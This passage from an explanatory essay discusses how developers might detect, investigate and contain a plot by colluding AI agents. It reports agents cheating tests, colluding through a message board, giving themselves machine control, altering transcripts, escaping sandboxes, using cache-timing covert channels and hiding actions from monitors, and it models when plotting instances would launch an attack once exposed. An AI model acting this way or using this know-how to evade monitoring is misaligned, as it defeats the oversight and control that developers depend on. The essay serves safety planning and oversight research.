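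Anthropic used restarts like this to study the Mythos 5 supply-chain attack and found that a warning in the agent's notes made a large difference. Shlegeris suggests letting a copy believe it has escaped, simulating what it would see, and watching what it does next. This might reveal parts of a plan that the original instance never reached. But a company that deceives its models this way may find it harder to convince them that its offers to pay for disclosure are honest.

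A developer can estimate how widespread a tendency is by replaying ordinary work. Suppose the developer replays 200 tasks chosen at random from those of 30,000 instances, and the model misbehaves in six. The best estimate is that about 900 instances would misbehave, with a 95% range of roughly 300 to 1,900. If the model misbehaves in none, the upper limit is still about 450, by the rule of three.

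These figures would be estimates of how many instances might misbehave, which can differ greatly from how many belong to the plot. In July, tens of thousands of agents worked on ExploitGym, but only about 1,200 used the message board. A developer that assumed every copy belonged to the plot would have been wrong about most of them, although many of those agents might have joined if they had found the board.

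### What it may not reveal

The misconduct may not recur when the developer restarts the model from an earlier point. If each replay has a one in 10,000 chance of reproducing it, 1,000 replays have only about a 10% chance of showing it again, and a 95% chance would take about 30,000. Restarting closer to the act makes it more likely to recur, but the developer then learns less about what led up to it.

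A replay also has to reproduce the other agents. If the developer restarts one of the Hugging Face attackers alone, without the messages that drew it into the attack, it may give up on its impossible task and look harmless.

Even recurring misconduct can look like an ordinary fault. OpenAI's review of past training found an agent that had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site, which had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had full control over the machine, gave itself the same control and changed the record. This kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but someone who caught only this agent might conclude that it was too eager, correct the browser's permissions and move on.

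The transcript can mislead investigators, because some of the July agents altered theirs by appearing to run one command while running another in the background. OpenAI found that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But some of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined had been altered, and Cotra adds in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents' techniques would affect the same transcripts a human might review. The two accounts are easiest to reconcile if OpenAI's monitors use a separate record that the agents did not alter. Otherwise, investigators who restart an agent from its transcript could start from a false version of what it did.

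A developer that suspects a plot will usually have to decide whether to stop its models long before a full investigation is finished. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish whether instances colluded, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and which training runs rewarded the behaviour. METR expects this to take weeks or months.

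### Would anyone stop?

In AI safety, a warning shot is an event that reveals a danger while there is still time to prevent something worse. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubted that such events would help much, and used the COVID-19 pandemic as a test case in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022). He had urged people to use the pandemic to win a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He saw almost no progress, even though the pandemic had killed millions and the research had little money behind it. He expected AI to be much harder, because the economic pressure to continue is enormous and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

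Some of Soares's readers thought he had drawn too much from one example. One listed cases in which governments had acted firmly, including the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the repair of computers before 2000, and the tracking of asteroids. Another suggested a warning shot might persuade the leading companies to slow down without any new law, and that this could give safety researchers a couple of years. A defender of Soares replied that these successes offer limited comfort because controlling AI is harder than anything governments have managed before.

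The response may depend on how clear the evidence is. A contributor to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* argues that catching an AI subverting its security would be enough if the only plausible explanation were that it was misaligned and trying to escape. Milder cases probably would not be enough. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that several earlier warning shots had no effect because even experts disagreed about what was happening. The Hugging Face attack was clearly serious, but people could still reasonably describe it as test cheating that got out of hand.

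Shlegeris has doubted since 2024 that catching an AI trying to escape would make developers stop. He told 80,000 Hours that a company might keep using a model it thought was more than 5% likely to be scheming, because its competitors might be more careless or countries might be unable to agree on a slowdown. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* therefore calls for plans that cover developers knowingly deploying scheming models.

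*AI 2027*, a scenario that a team of forecasters published in 2025, includes both responses. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain finds signs that its most capable model, Agent-4, is misaligned. In one ending, the company keeps using Agent-4 after retraining makes the warning signs disappear, and the AIs eventually take over. In the other, it cuts off the shared memory through which the copies communicate, investigates, and shuts the model down. The scenario illustrates how much could depend on one decision made with incomplete evidence, though it is not evidence about what companies will do.

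### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI gave up more than the most pessimistic observers would have predicted. It immediately shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The research model it withdrew was probably a small loss, because it was a prototype the company had never planned to release, but the later pauses affected models it intended to sell.

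| What OpenAI stopped | When | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| The main research model behind the attack, and models derived from it | 25 July | OpenAI moved the main model's family to restricted storage |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced in August | Training resumed |
| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Still on hold in August | OpenAI first ran smaller-scale training to check its safeguards |
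| Training and internal use of its most capable models | From 20 September | Both resumed on 1 October, without live internet access |

OpenAI used the August pause to test and strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. It later acknowledged that it had not halted all research. At the end of August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it too had held back, halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

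The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. At the end of that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, Astra had not reliably stayed within its authority.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the September pause lasted 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had agents try to break out of its systems, and the agents found ways to escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet. The company fixed the flaws and reported that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That finding does not rule out routes that would take more effort to exploit.

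The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses during a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but on 22 October they said they had not verified the fixes.

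The pauses don't settle the argument with Soares, who was writing mainly about governments. They partly fit the suggestion that companies might slow down on their own for a couple of years, but the two training pauses with known lengths lasted 25 days in total. They also fit Shlegeris's expectation that developers would keep working with models they could not fully trust. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* quotes the company's explanation that frontier training should take place offline, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. OpenAI thus resumed training because it thought it could contain its models better, rather than because it had shown that they would no longer try to get out.

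None of this shows what a company would do if it caught a model secretly trying to take over. That discovery would be more frightening, but the company might also have to give up its main product for much longer than 11 days.

### When exposure prompts the others to act

Members of a plot that learn of a coming shutdown may decide to act at once. Let *w* be their chance of success if they wait until they are ready and nobody stops them first, *n* their chance if they start now, and *q* the chance that the developer shuts them down while they wait. If they care only about success, starting now is better for them when

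*n* > (1 − *q*)*w*

Suppose *w* is 30% and *n* is 5%. Before anyone is caught, the members might put *q* at 20%, so waiting gives them a 24% chance and they stay quiet. If they learn that the developer plans to shut them all down next week, *q* might rise to 95%. Waiting then gives them only a 1.5% chance, so they should start immediately.

In this example the exposure provokes an attack, but it still cuts the plot's chance of success from 24% to 5%. A shutdown without notice could cut it further. The danger is greater if the members are almost ready. If *n* were 25%, they would start even without the exposure, and a developer that had caught one of them might have only hours to respond.

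Other instances can learn that one has been caught only if the news enters their contexts. Shlegeris considers this an advantage for the developer, since human spies can go home and talk to one another where their employer isn't listening. But to keep that advantage, the developer would have to keep its agents away from the investigation, and many companies use agents to read alerts and search logs. A caught member's silence could also alert the others if they expect regular messages from it. And if the developer publicly warns other companies, plotters with internet access may read the warning too.

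A company would reduce the risk by cutting the links between instances before questioning any of them, as OpenBrain does. It would probably have to plan and test the cut-off first, which would be hard to hide from a model that helps run its cybersecurity. It is also hard to be sure that every link is gone. According to The Hans India, agents in separate environments in one of OpenAI's tests exchanged information through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory cache, although they had no network connection or writable shared files.

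The plan works in the ending where OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), departs from that ending, and a reader points out in a comment that the later scenario assumes Agent-4 resists. The July agents were only trying to get passing scores, so their behavior gives little indication of which scenario is more realistic.

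### Removing the behaviour but leaving the motive

After stopping a plot, a developer will want to use its models again, and the obvious remedy is to train them not to do what it caught them doing. This training may remove the motive, or it may only teach the models to avoid that one act or to do it where nobody looks. For example, agents that want a passing score by any means could stop using message boards and find another way to cheat.

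Once the model has trained on the test that caught it, repeating that test cannot show whether the training removed the motive or only hid it. If the developer thinks the two are equally likely, and the model would pass either way, a pass leaves the chance that the motive is gone at 50%. If a new kind of test would catch a concealing model 30% of the time, passing it once raises that chance to about 59%, and passing five independent tests of this kind raises it to about 86%. The developer would have to keep these tests out of training, or they would become as uninformative as the old one.

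Counting incidents without separating them by severity can also hide a growing problem. When OpenAI reviewed one training run behind the main attacking model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, had risen sharply.

OpenAI plans specific corrections for each kind of misconduct it observed, and broader changes such as training models to be more honest and looking for failures that existing tests miss. The broader changes matter more if the motive came from training that several models share. OpenAI found that some of its other models had also learned in training to use improvised channels, so it could withdraw the family behind most of the attack and still have models with a similar tendency. AISI's September tests also give some reason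 for concern, because the newer GPT-6 Astra made unrequested attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.
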